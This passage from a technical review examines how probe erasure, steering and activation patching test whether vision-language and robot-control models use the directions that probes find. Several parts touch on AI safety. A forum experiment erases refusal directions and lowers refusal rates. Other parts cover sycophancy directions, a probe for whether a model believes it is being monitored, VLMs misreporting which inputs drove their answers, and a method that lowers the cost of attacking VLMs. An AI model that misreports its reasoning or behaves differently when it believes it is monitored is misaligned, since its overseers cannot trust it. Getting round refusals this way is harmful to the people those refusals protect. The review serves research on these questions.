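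Suppose two features are equally active, with f = 2. The first has w·d = 0.5 and g = 0.1, so removing it shifts the probe's score by 1.0 and the logit difference by 0.2. The second has w·d = 0.1 and g = 1, so removing it shifts the score by 0.2 and the logit difference by 2.0. If the logit for "True" leads by 1.5, only the second removal flips the answer.

The last row of the table shows that the two effects can also occur together. Features selected by both their activity and their alignment changed the score and the answers most. Tiwari and colleagues therefore blame selection by alignment alone, not probes in general.

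Projecting out the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use it. However, most answers stayed the same without the direction, even though the probe was almost perfect. Removing shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest. Replacing each feature's activity with its average would help show how much of this effect comes from the shift towards zero. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

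### Directions that detect and steer but do not silence

A direction can detect and steer a behaviour even when erasing the direction fails to silence it. An independent researcher compared these three uses on refusal and sycophancy in an experiment posted on a forum. The researcher found directions using the difference of class means or logistic regression, then steered by subtracting multiples of the direction and silenced by projecting it out.

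| Model and behaviour | Does erasing the difference of means silence it? | Does erasing the logistic regression direction silence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, the rate rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | No, at three of four checkpoints |

All the directions could steer the model. A proposed explanation is that the difference of means, d, combines the direction the model uses with anything else that differs between the classes. If the prompts a model refuses are also longer on average, d includes a component for length.

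Steering can succeed with a direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses, because the experimenter can always add more of it. Erasing that direction may leave most of the signal in place. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls refusal, the second tracks prompt length, and d = (1, 3). Projecting d out of an activation (a, b) changes the first coordinate from a to 0.9a − 0.3b. Most of the refusal signal survives, and for a short prompt with a = 1 and b = −1 it rises to 1.2. But adding a vector of length 10 along d raises the first coordinate by 3.2, which may be enough to cause a refusal.

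To check for this, the author removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and recomputed the difference of means. On Gemma-2, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the old one, and erasing the new one lowered the refusal rate by 17 percentage points. On Llama-3, the two directions were nearly identical, and erasing the original had worked.

This is one person's work on two behaviours. The author chose the threshold for switching to the corrected direction, a cosine of 0.80, using the same results it was meant to predict. The Mistral result is also unclear, because the difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.49 there, which contradicts the statement that every direction detected its behaviour. Still, the difference of means worked better than logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth*, so the two studies together suggest that neither recipe is always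 right and that experimenters should try both.

### Erasure in robot-control models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Erasure is easier to evaluate in these models than in a VLM that answers questions, because the robot either completes its task or does not. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models, mostly in simulation.

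In the model π0.5, linear probes predicted the robot's movements from activations with an R² of 97 to 98%, explaining almost all the variation. After the researchers projected out the probe directions, R² fell to about zero and the robot failed its tasks. They conclude that the model relies on these directions, which is plausible because information about the next movement should matter for making it. However, they give no failure rate or comparison with random directions alongside this result. A robot can fail for many reasons, so failure alone does not show which information was missing.

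Their SAE ablations are more specific. π0.5 succeeded 93% of the time on a set of object-handling tasks. Success stayed at 93% when they removed a feature chosen because it was more active in tasks with a certain concept, such as a particular object. It fell by 14 percentage points when they removed a feature chosen because it tracked the robot's movements. The concept feature could therefore identify tasks, but the model did not need it to perform them.

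Across the five models, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task pairs. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that the models spread each concept over several features. But the result would be the same if the features did not matter, and removing several related features at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

### When erasure changes nothing

If erasing a mirage direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or the erasure may have been incomplete. The first check is to train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations. If they still predict the label, the experiment has not tested whether the model needs the information.

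Redundancy is harder to rule out. The model may carry the same information along another direction, at other token positions or in features that the experimenter did not remove. Removing more can help, but it does not always. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features one after another, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones pushed the answers in the opposite direction. Testing only the full set would have shown a much smaller effect.

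Later layers can also restore what an earlier edit removed. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and trained probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible, later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after edits in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after edits in the upper layers. When the word was hidden, later layers restored less of this information. After erasure at the second layer, later probes reached 33 to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common class.

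A VLM can recover an erased concept in many ways. Attention can copy the information from positions that the experimenter did not edit, and Qwen3-VL adds image features again at several layers. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. This blocks more of these ways to recover the concept but also increases the risk of damage.

Erasure may be applied at the wrong layer. When the word was hidden, erasing coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a mirage probe scores highest may therefore not be the one where erasure would matter.

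Finally, the sample may be too small. If none of 100 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be about 3%. The test images may also all support the answer that the wording suggests. In the pneumonia example, the model would then answer "yes" even if the erasure had made it use the X-ray.

### When erasure changes the behaviour

Erasing a direction may change behaviour by damaging other information the model uses. The usual control is to remove random directions, but a single random direction is a weak comparison because, in a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions, it contains on average only 0.04% of an activation's squared length. A probe direction may contain far more. A fairer control removes a direction with as much variation as the probe direction. In a related check, Tiwari and colleagues found that the features most aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the activation's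 length and the shared features for 5.7%. Removing the shared features flipped more answers even though it was the smaller edit.

Erasing the learned direction can also damage a correlated property, which a control that erases random directions will not reveal. If mirage labels partly track how predictable a question's answer is, the erasure might change the model's answers by worsening its estimate of what the text suggests, without making it use the image. A validation probe for predictability, trained on questions where predictability is unrelated to the mirage label, would show whether the erasure had changed that property. Erasing predictability on its own would then show how much of the effect it can explain.

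## Adding a direction to test whether it can change behaviour

Erasure tests whether a model needs a direction. Steering tests whether adding the direction can produce a behaviour. As the model runs, the experimenter replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets how far to push and which way. The rest of the test runs as it does for erasure.

### Direction, layer, tokens and strength

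Most multimodal studies take v from a difference of class means or from the weights of a probe. Probe weights may need converting first. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained probes on activations rescaled to give every coordinate a standard deviation of 1. To steer, they divided the weights by the original standard deviations and scaled the result to length 1. The probe's score rises fastest along this direction, but the direction can favour coordinates that normally vary little. If two coordinates have equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a push of length 1 moves the first by 0.001 standard deviations and the second by 10.

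The layer where αv is added determines how much processing follows. Almost none follows the last layer. If u is the output matrix's vector for "cat", adding αv there raises the logit of "cat" by α(u·v), ignoring the final rescaling, so the model may say "cat" without any change in how it processed the image. When αv is added at an early layer, later layers can combine it with everything else in the image, but the model may not yet represent the concept along v.

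Adding a direction at the image tokens changes the visual information available to later positions, while adding it at the last text token affects the answer more directly. A mirage direction would have to be added at the text positions, since the image tokens come before the question.

Strengths are hard to compare between studies because studies scale the added vector differently. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, leave v at its natural length, so α = 1 adds the average difference between images with a concept and images without it. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, scale the vector so that α = 1 adds one the same length as the object's average image token, which is a very large edit.

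### Why a large push proves little

Suppose a VLM answers "fracture" when the first coordinate of an activation is above 0. The second coordinate encodes the X-ray machine's grain, which the model does not use. One manufacturer sells mainly to emergency departments, where fractures are common. The difference between the mean activations for two manufacturers is then d = (0.4, 4), which is mostly grain but includes some evidence of fracture.

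An X-ray of an intact bone has a first coordinate of −1. A push along the fracture direction, (1, 0), changes the model's answer if the push is longer than 1. A push along d also changes the answer if its length is just over 10, because a tenth of that push lies along the fracture direction. An experimenter who saw only the changed answer might wrongly conclude that the model diagnoses fractures from the make of the machine.

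If v is at an angle θ to the direction the model reads, the push has to be 1/cos θ times as long to have the same effect. Even a random direction can change the answer if the push is long enough. In 2,560 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.02, and a push of length 50 would change the answer for about one random direction in six. In a real model, a push that long would probably disrupt much else too.

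### Controls

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect | A correlated direction can also beat random ones |
| Directions at right angles to v | A competing property explains the effect | Only the properties somebody chose to test |
| The same direction at the wrong layer | The push works wherever it enters | Neighbouring layers may share directions |
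| Several strengths, with both signs | A sudden jump at one extreme strength | A correlated direction can have a graded effect |
| Coherence of the output | The model has broken down | Fluent answers can be wrong |

A random direction at right angles to v adds little to the first control, because almost all random directions are already nearly perpendicular to v. A direction with a meaning is more useful. In the fracture example, the manufacturer direction would have a larger effect than most random directions and show a smooth dose-response curve. But if the experimenter removed its fracture component and pushed along what remained, (0, 1), the answer would not change at any strength.

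An audit scheme proposed on a forum turns such controls into graded verdicts. It judges necessity from erasure and sufficiency from steering. The possible verdicts on sufficiency are:

- The probe does not beat chance.
- A text baseline does as well as the probe.
- The push did not change the model's internal state, so the test allows no conclusion.
- The push has no more effect than the controls.
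- The direction is causally sufficient, because it beats random, orthogonal and wrong-layer controls and its effect grows with strength.
- The experiment is too incomplete for any of these verdicts, for example because it has fewer than 20 steered prompts per condition.

The scheme is one person's proposal, and its thresholds are judgement calls. The author tested it on a known refusal direction. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 98%, which was 34 to 50 points above the controls. Subtracting it changed the rate by 18 points, but an orthogonal direction changed it by 17. The top verdict requires a direction to beat the controls both when added and when subtracted, so this one did not receive it, even though erasing the direction cut refusals from 79% to 47%.

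The author also audited a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. The author called this result inconclusive because two automatic judges agreed that the target behaviour was absent from about 99% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about zero because judges who almost always give the same verdict would agree that often by chance. A behaviour that does not show in the output would cause the same problem at any steering strength.

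### Turning one object into another

Rajaram and colleagues tested steering in LLaVA-NeXT with random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as "hay" and "pizza". They averaged activations over the image tokens, took the difference between the two class means, and added it at every image token of a picture from the original class. The model then answered questions such as what the picture showed and how large its subject usually is.

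GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class. The researchers plotted the two ratings against each other for a range of steering strengths to show whether a vector can shift the description towards the target class before it makes the text incoherent. Human raters' choices correlated strongly with both ratings.

The steered descriptions kept parts of the original scene. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described an outdoor picnic. It described two lions as two people in lion costumes at a moderate steering strength, and as two people with backpacks at a higher one. These blends suggest that later layers combined the steering with other information from the picture. They would be hard to explain if steering had only made the model output the word "pizza".

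The experiment shows that the model can use these directions when it describes an image. Each direction may still contain more than the object's class, since pictures of pizza also tend to include tables and other food.

### Matching the effect of a real image

Deng and colleagues compared the effect of steering with the effect of adding the concept to the image itself. They used 100 image pairs per concept, such as the same scene with and without a cat, and computed v from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Across six VLMs, steering at the best layer succeeded on average in 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. GPT-4o judged success and was also allowed to count cases where the unsteered text already contained the concept and the steered text kept it, so steering may not have caused some of the successes.

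Their faithfulness ratio uses the logit ℓ of the word for the concept. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the images with and without the concept,

ρ = Σ [ℓ(x⁻, steered) − ℓ(x⁻)] / Σ [ℓ(x⁺) − ℓ(x⁻)]

where both sums run over the image pairs. If a real cat raises the logit of "cat" by 5 on average and steering raises it by 4.5, ρ is 0.9. The reported values range from 0.78 to 0.98, and Deng and colleagues take them as strong evidence that the vectors represent the concepts and are not arbitrary adversarial pushes.

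The strength of this evidence depends on the layer where v is added, which the paper does not state. At the last layer, ℓ is approximately u·h, so steering with α = 1 raises ℓ by u·v for every pair. Since v is the average of h(x⁺) − h(x⁻), the total rise equals the denominator, and ρ is 1 for any concept. A ratio near 1 is therefore informative only if v is added early enough for several layers to process it.

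A match on one logit is also weak evidence about the text the model writes. With α = 5, success collapsed when the direction was added in the final layers, even though the logit of the target word and the text's overall similarity to the concept kept rising. When the researchers subtracted the vector for an object in the image, the model mentioned the object less often, even though the logit of the object's name rose enough to multiply the name's unnormalised probability by 10⁶ to 10⁸.

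Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by attending more to the image. But softmax depends on the differences between logits, so a word can become less likely even when its logit rises, if other words' logits rise more. Measuring the target word's logit relative to the alternatives would test this simpler explanation.

### Information that a model has but does not report

In the driving study, Theodoridis and colleagues simulated traffic scenes that differed in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's indicators was lit. They trained probes on VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters and compared each probe's accuracy with the model's own.

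They call a wrong answer a perceptual failure if a linear probe can't recover the relevant information from the last layer, and a cognitive failure if it can. They use the last layer because only a linear step remains between it and the logits.

The truck's indicator gives clear examples of cognitive failure. The table shows results at a distance of 5 metres, where guessing would be right half the time. The last column gives the share of descriptions that steering switched from one side to the other.

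| Model | Probe accuracy | Model accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77% (36 of 47) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97% (32 of 33) |
| VST-SFT | 98.1% | 58.0% | 97% (37 of 38) |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 99.9% | 50.0% | 84% (26 of 31) |
| DriveFusionQA | 89.2% | 50.0% | 88% (15 of 17) |

Steering worked about as well in models that could not answer the question as in models that always got it right. A direction can therefore change what a model writes even if its answers do not normally reflect the information the direction encodes.

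The comparison is imperfect because the accuracy test asked for one word and the steering test asked for a description. Whether a model uses the information also depends on the prompt. Accuracy fell to 50% for Ovis2.5 and 52% for Qwen3-VL when the researchers asked the question without listing the possible answers and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right". For this task they also steered the last token, at layer 27 in the examples they show, so steering may have mainly affected the choice of word.

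The criterion for success was also lenient. The researchers tried five strengths on each image and counted a success if any of them produced the target while the rest of the description stayed accurate. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of working by luck, 67% of images would count as successes. The researchers report no comparison with random directions.

Steering can also fail when a probe decodes the property well, as it did for the number of pedestrians in DriveFusionQA. Steering the model from one pedestrian to two worked in only 3 of 38 cases, and the model often gave a generic sentence about driving forward instead. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the count's influence on the output, but they did not search widely for a better layer or set of tokens.

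The researchers also checked whether the directions were specific to one dataset. Probes for the presence of a pedestrian and of a traffic barrel generally had more similar weights than probes for different concepts. Probes trained on simulated scenes also worked on real street photographs, with accuracies of 82 to 98% for the presence of pedestrians and 62 to 90% for their number. This transfer makes it less likely that the probes rely on quirks of the simulator, but it is evidence only about decoding, because the researchers did not repeat the steering on the photographs.

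### Directions from text

A direction can also come from text alone. For the same pairs of ImageNet classes, Rajaram and colleagues took the difference between the output vectors for the two class names, and the difference between the activations that the names produced when the model read them as text. Neither kind of vector steered better than random ones when added to the image tokens. LLaVA-NeXT apparently represents a picture of a pizza differently from the word "pizza", at least at the layers where it still reads the image tokens.

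Another group reports in a forum post that text-derived vectors worked for a different purpose. They took vectors for general ideas such as counting and spatial relations from a text-only language model and added them to VLMs built on that model. On a benchmark of simple shapes, one such vector raised the counting accuracy of Idefics3-8B from 59.8% to 94.0%. The group had tuned the layer and strength on another benchmark. The post compares the vectors with prompting, but not with random vectors tuned in the same way.

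The two results are compatible, because a vector for "counting" may change which task the model performs, while a vector for "pizza" has to replace the content of a picture. If a text-derived vector changes the model's behaviour, that is good evidence that text and images share a representation, because the vector can't have picked up incidental features of a set of pictures. If it doesn't, the model may still use the concept in a form specific to images.

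### Directions from the model's own decoder

De Senneville and colleagues derive directions from the VLM's language model, which they call the decoder. They ask a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and compute how the decoder's final activation responds to small changes in the object's image tokens. These responses form a matrix of derivatives, J, which they average over a few images. To steer from yellow to pink, they use

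δ = Jᵀ(u_pink − u_yellow)

where each u is the output vector for a word. To a first approximation, δ is the direction in which a push of given length most increases the logit of "pink" relative to "yellow". Estimating it for a question about colour requires no colour labels.

They compared this method with a trained linear probe and with class means in Qwen3-VL-4B, using 16 images for each of four concepts. Detection means using the activations to pick the correct concept out of the four, and steering means making the model answer with the target concept.

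| Source of direction | Colour detected | Colour steered | Object name detected | Object name steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 55.0% | 26.0% | 86.8% | 9.7% |
| Class means | 49.4% | 19.8% | 84.0% | 21.3% |
| Decoder | 72.5% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 43.8% |

The trained probe was the best at detecting object names but the worst at steering them. With 256 images per concept, its steering success rose to 57.0% for colour but fell to 5.0% for object names. Detection accuracy therefore poorly predicts whether adding the same direction will steer the model.

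The decoder's directions were also more specific. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method so that 40% of attempts to change a yes/no answer about an attribute succeeded. At those strengths, the trained probe changed the name the model gave the object in 16.8% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the decoder's direction.

The method constructs δ so that the decoder's answer is sensitive to it, which makes successful steering less surprising than it would be for a probe. De Senneville and colleagues reduced this advantage by wording the steering question differently from the one they had used to find δ. Even so, real images may not differ along a direction that strongly affects an answer. The researchers also note that the method makes it possible to attack VLMs with fewer resources.

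For mirages, the method would need a question whose answer reveals whether the model used the image. An experimenter could ask the model directly, but Javadov and colleagues found that VLMs often misreport which inputs determined their answers, so a direction obtained this way might change only the model's reports about its image use.

### A changed answer can mean three things

Juanico and Atienza (2026), in *FLIP*, point out that a changed answer may reflect better use of the image, general instability or plain degradation. Their method does not add a direction, and they do not regard it as steering. It takes the final activation z, just before the model computes its logits, and raises every component below a threshold ϑ to that threshold:

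z̃ = max(z, ϑ)

They applied this to Qwen3-VL-4B with 7,056 pairs of photographs and prompts. In one prompt they asked the model to draw boxes around all objects of a given kind, and in another they asked how many there were. The table shows the change in recall, the share of real objects that the model found.

| Threshold ϑ | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| −50 | +0.2 |
| −5 | +2.7 |
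| −1 | +4.8 |
| 0 | +5.9 |
| 0.5 | +2.6 |
| 1 | −53.1 |

An experimenter would report an improvement after testing only ϑ = 0, but a collapse after testing only ϑ = 1. The shape of the curve is not enough to show that the model was using the image better, because clipping the activation or adding a constant to it also made performance rise and then fall.

Juanico and Atienza therefore add three requirements. Counting errors must fall at the strengths where detection improves, the gain must disappear when they shuffle the activation's components, and a task about left and right must not show the same gain. The intervention met all three at the final activation but not at the earlier layers they tested.

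These results could also come from a general shift towards "more" rather than better use of the image. Recall does not penalise false boxes, so a model can score higher by drawing more of them. If the model usually counts too few objects, the same shift would also reduce its counting errors, but would not help with left and right. Measuring precision, which falls when a model draws false boxes, would help to separate the two explanations.

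### Why the target had to be visible

Successful steering with good controls shows that a change along v, at a certain layer and strength, can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way. This is why some directions in the refusal experiments could steer the model even though erasing them did not stop the behaviour.

In all these experiments, researchers could also say before steering the model which output would count as success, such as a description that mentions pizza, names the other indicator or calls a taxi pink. Even computing ρ requires a word whose logit expresses the concept, but no word in an answer about pneumonia expresses whether the model relied on the X-ray.

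As with erasure, pushing the model away from the mirage direction could make it read the X-ray of the diseased lungs without changing its answer from "yes". The dose-response curve would then be flat, and random directions would give the same result. If the answer changed to "no", it would be wrong, and the change would look more like damage than better use of the image.

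## Swapping activations between runs of a vision-language model

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. Unlike steering, it doesn't require the experimenter to build a vector or choose its strength. Researchers mostly use it to locate information within a VLM, but a restricted version can test a single direction.

### One patch, step by step

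Suppose a VLM sees a photograph of a banana that somebody has recoloured blue. Asked for the banana's colour, it answers "blue". With the original photograph, it answers "yellow". A patching experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the yellow banana and record its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run it on the blue banana with the same question. This is the target run.
3. Choose a site, which is a layer and one or more token positions.
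4. Run the model on the blue banana again, but replace the activations at the site with those from the source run, and let the later layers continue from there.

If the answer changes to "yellow", the site carried information that can determine the answer. To measure smaller effects, let Δ be the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "blue". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, compute the share of the difference between the runs that the patch transfers:

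R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

If Δ is 6 in the source run and −4 in the target run, a patch that raises it to −1 has R = 0.3, but the model still outputs "blue", so counting only flipped answers would miss the effect. A patch that raises Δ to 2 has R = 0.6 and flips the answer.

The token positions in the two runs have to line up. Two images of the same size usually produce the same number of tokens, but paraphrases of a question often differ in length.

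The formula also needs two runs with different answers. If a model gives "yes" the same lead for a diseased X-ray and a healthy one, the denominator is zero and R is undefined. This happens in a mirage. Patching between two images can therefore trace image content that affects the answer, but it gives no score when the model ignores the image. A test of a mirage direction needs two runs that differ in whether the model uses its image.

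### Choosing the second image

Many experimenters make the second run by adding noise to the image. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added noise to 500 photographs and asked two VLMs about objects in them. They then restored one component at a time to its value from the clean run. Restoring the attention output at the last token in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect on the probability of "yes". But the correct answer was always "yes", so restoring a component that makes the model agree more readily would also have a strong effect.

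Noise can also point to the wrong layers. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared noise with pairs of real photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. In BLIP, an older VLM, the pairs revealed effects of MLPs in the middle layers, while noise revealed effects only in the last layer. The researchers trust the pairs more, partly because studies of text models had also found middle layers important. This is reasonable, but it assumes that VLMs work similarly to text models.

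Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, added strong noise to the image tokens of five VLMs and asked about objects that were often absent. Restoring certain components' activations from the clean run favoured the correct answer when the model had originally been right, and the wrong answer when it had hallucinated. The method makes this reversal likely, because restoring activations from a run that gave the wrong answer tends to bring that answer back, but they treat it as a discovery about the mechanism. Their suppression test is more informative, because scaling down the components they had linked to hallucination reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

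If one run uses a blank image, the two runs differ in whether a picture is present as well as in the banana's colour. A patch from the yellow run might then change the answer by indicating that a picture is present, which could be enough for the model to output "yellow" even if the patch carries no information about colour.

Comparing an image with an edited copy gives the narrowest contrast between runs. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used one tool to outline the relevant part of a picture and another to repaint it. They discarded about 10% of the edits, which had failed or had changed something else. Even a successful edit can leave artefacts or produce an unusual object, such as a blue banana, so a patch may carry information that the picture looks odd as well as information about the colour.

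Wang and colleagues also kept only questions the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. This ensures there is an effect to trace, but excludes cases where the model ignored the image and repeated its answer.

### Patching every position or only the last

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 recoloured objects. They wanted to know whether a VLM that calls a blue banana "yellow" has failed to encode the blue or has encoded it without acting on it.

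They report probe results for seven of them. Linear probes decoded the colour with an AUROC of 0.865 to 1.000 a tenth of the way through the network, and at least 0.987 by the middle. The probes were about equally confident when the model reported the pictured colour and when it reported the usual one (average differences were at most 0.022), so the colour was decodable whether or not it determined the answer.

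The researchers then patched nine of the models, using 100 pictures for each. They copied activations at a single layer from the run on the ordinary picture into the run on the recoloured one.

| Positions patched | Answers flipped from the pictured colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| Text tokens | 0–2% |
| Image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

In seven of the models, patching the image tokens had 97 to 101% of the effect of patching everything. The share was 81% for InternVL2-8B and 70% for Qwen2-VL-7B, where some of the colour information may already have moved to the text positions.

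Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text models, does not work for VLMs, but whether it works depends on the layer. In their examples, they patched layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. After those layers, the last token and the other text tokens can still attend to the image tokens, which still encode blue. The near-zero results therefore do not show that text positions contain no colour information.

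A last-token patch at the last layer has to work, because the next word depends only on that activation. Lietzow and colleagues patched the last token at every layer of five VLMs. Most of the effect arose in a range of layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through the network.

The full-sequence result is also less informative than it looks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing the activations at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect on the next token as replacing the whole input. This holds for inputs of equal length in a model whose layers read only the output of the layer before. The later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the yellow banana, so they produce the same answer. (Qwen3-VL is an exception in its early layers, because it injects image features at several of them.)

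Full-sequence patching would have worked equally well at any layer, so its success does not show that the chosen layer is special. The flip rate was below 100% because some models had already answered with the usual colour and others switched to a third word.

No answer flipped from the usual colour to the pictured one. The patches always came from an ordinary picture, in which the banana is yellow, so they contained nothing that would make the model say "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues nevertheless take the lack of flips as evidence that the layer's influence runs in one direction.

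Patching only the image tokens shows that, at the chosen layer, most of the colour information that affected the answer was still at the image positions. It does not show that the model uses the probe direction, because the patch replaces thousands of numbers at each of hundreds of positions, and the component along the probe direction is only a small part of them. The answer would flip in the same way if later layers read the colour along a completely different direction.

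The same study tested directions separately by steering three models towards the pictured colour. On 293 held-out pictures, steering raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points from baselines of 84 to 88%. In the model with the largest gain, steering corrected 14 wrong answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. These figures are for the best of five layers in each model, so selection may have inflated them. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between recoloured and ordinary pictures, so it might make the model favour unusual colours in general. A test on ordinary pictures would show whether it does.

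### Pushing along one direction at one word

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested a more specific intervention, which they call direction patching. They asked ten VLMs which quarter of a picture contained a certain object, with the options A to D. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the object's name separately for each quarter. To push an object from one quarter to another, they changed the activation h at its name to

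h′ = h + α(C_target − C_source)

where each C is the average for one quarter. Despite the name, this is steering in the sense used above, because it adds a difference of class means and copies nothing from a second run. The main experiments at the object's name used α = 5, or five times the average difference between the two classes.

The researchers measured how often the push made the target letter the most likely of the four, and subtracted the rate for random directions of equal length. When the prompt asked for only the letter, the effect at the best layer was positive in all ten models, ranging from 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B to 0.33 in Janus-Pro-7B. The effect peaked at layers 12 to 32, although earlier research had found the direction in early layers. Wang and Xu conclude that VLMs encode an object's position well before it affects the answer.

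The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because on a second dataset the push already had an effect of about 0.08 at layer 4 in the four models with full results. The strength of the push also matters, since with α = 1 no model's effect at the object's name was above 0.053. A small effect is understandable because the image tokens still encode the original position, but the larger effects required a push far beyond the usual difference.

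Two controls support the direction's specificity. Pushing along the wrong spatial axis had effects between −0.018 and 0.031, and pushing at an unrelated word had effects between −0.017 and 0.006.

A third control replaced the picture with a plain grey one. In the two models tested, the effect fell from about 0.16 to within 0.04 of zero. Wang and Xu take this as evidence that the direction reflects image content and not a language prior. However, a direction that supplied an object's location to the model might be expected to work on a blank picture too. The effect may instead have fallen because the models process blank pictures differently.

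The effect of the push also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the push changed the most likely letter by at most 0.006 in eight of the ten models. Wang and Xu conclude that written reasoning suppresses the immediate route from the object's name to the answer. Two other prompts, which told the model to look at the object first, restored the effect.

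Timing may explain much of this pattern. The researchers read the letters' logits directly after the prompt, when a model that has to reason first would not yet print a letter. Unlike the step-by-step prompt, both prompts that restored the effect told the model to answer with only the letter. In three models, the researchers also read the logits just before the model printed its answer, and there the push at layer 16 raised the target letter's logit by 0.31 to 0.54. When they let the models reason and answer in full, the push lowered the accuracy of three models by 13 to 16 points.

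In Janus, the push changed the logits but barely changed the generated answers. With one of the prompts about looking at the object, it had an effect of 0.40 on the most likely letter, the largest for any push at the object's name. Accuracy in full generation rose only from 57.5% to 60.3%, and with the letter-only prompt it stayed at 50.0%. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus generates its answers through a pathway that this direction does not affect.

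The choice of layer could also be responsible. The generation test intervened on Janus at layer 16, but the letter-only effect had peaked at layer 12 and, on the second dataset, had almost disappeared by layer 16. Measuring logits and generated answers at the same layer would settle this.

### Combining patching with removal

Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed and changed the question. For example, they showed five VLMs a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The first answer should come from the picture and the second from general knowledge. The models did well on the first question, but on the second they gave the usual colour for only 18 to 56% of the recoloured pictures. The researchers analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly.

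They first patched the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token. In each model, only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had an effect that stood out. Copying the output of such a head from the run about the pictured strawberry could make a model name the pictured colour when asked about strawberries in general. Copying in the other direction almost never changed the answer.

They then set the outputs of all the heads that had promoted the source run's answer to zero.

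| Question | Answers flipped after removing the heads |
|---|---|
| What colour are they usually? | 68–96% |
| What colour is this one? | 0.8–7.5% |

Patching shows that a head's output can change which answer the model gives, and removing these heads shows that the model needs them to answer from knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that VLMs answer from the picture by default and that a small set of heads overrides this default.

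But the heads may carry the instruction rather than the knowledge. The two runs differed in their questions, so patching would also pick out heads that pass on the word "usually". Without that word, a model would naturally give the pictured colour. The researchers acknowledge this and also selected heads using runs with different pictures and the same question. Removing those heads flipped 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers about the pictured colour, so the asymmetry partly depends on how the heads are chosen.

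This design is close to what a mirage experiment needs, because the picture is the same in both runs while the source of the answer differs. But a blue strawberry makes the two answers disagree, so the output reveals the source, which it doesn't in the pneumonia example because the answers agree. The heads involved may also be different, because in a mirage nobody has told the model to answer from general knowledge.

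The results also show that a strong language prior does not always make a model ignore its image. A model relying only on prior knowledge would call almost any strawberry red, but the models still reported the pictured colour in at least 86% of cases when asked for it. Naming a colour is much easier than reading an X-ray, so this may not hold for medical questions.

### Reasoning steps that never become text

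Some VLMs reason with latent tokens, which are vectors they feed back into themselves without turning them into words. The printed answer doesn't show whether the model used these tokens. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested this in five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that they had trained to produce latent tokens resembling the encoding of a relevant image region.

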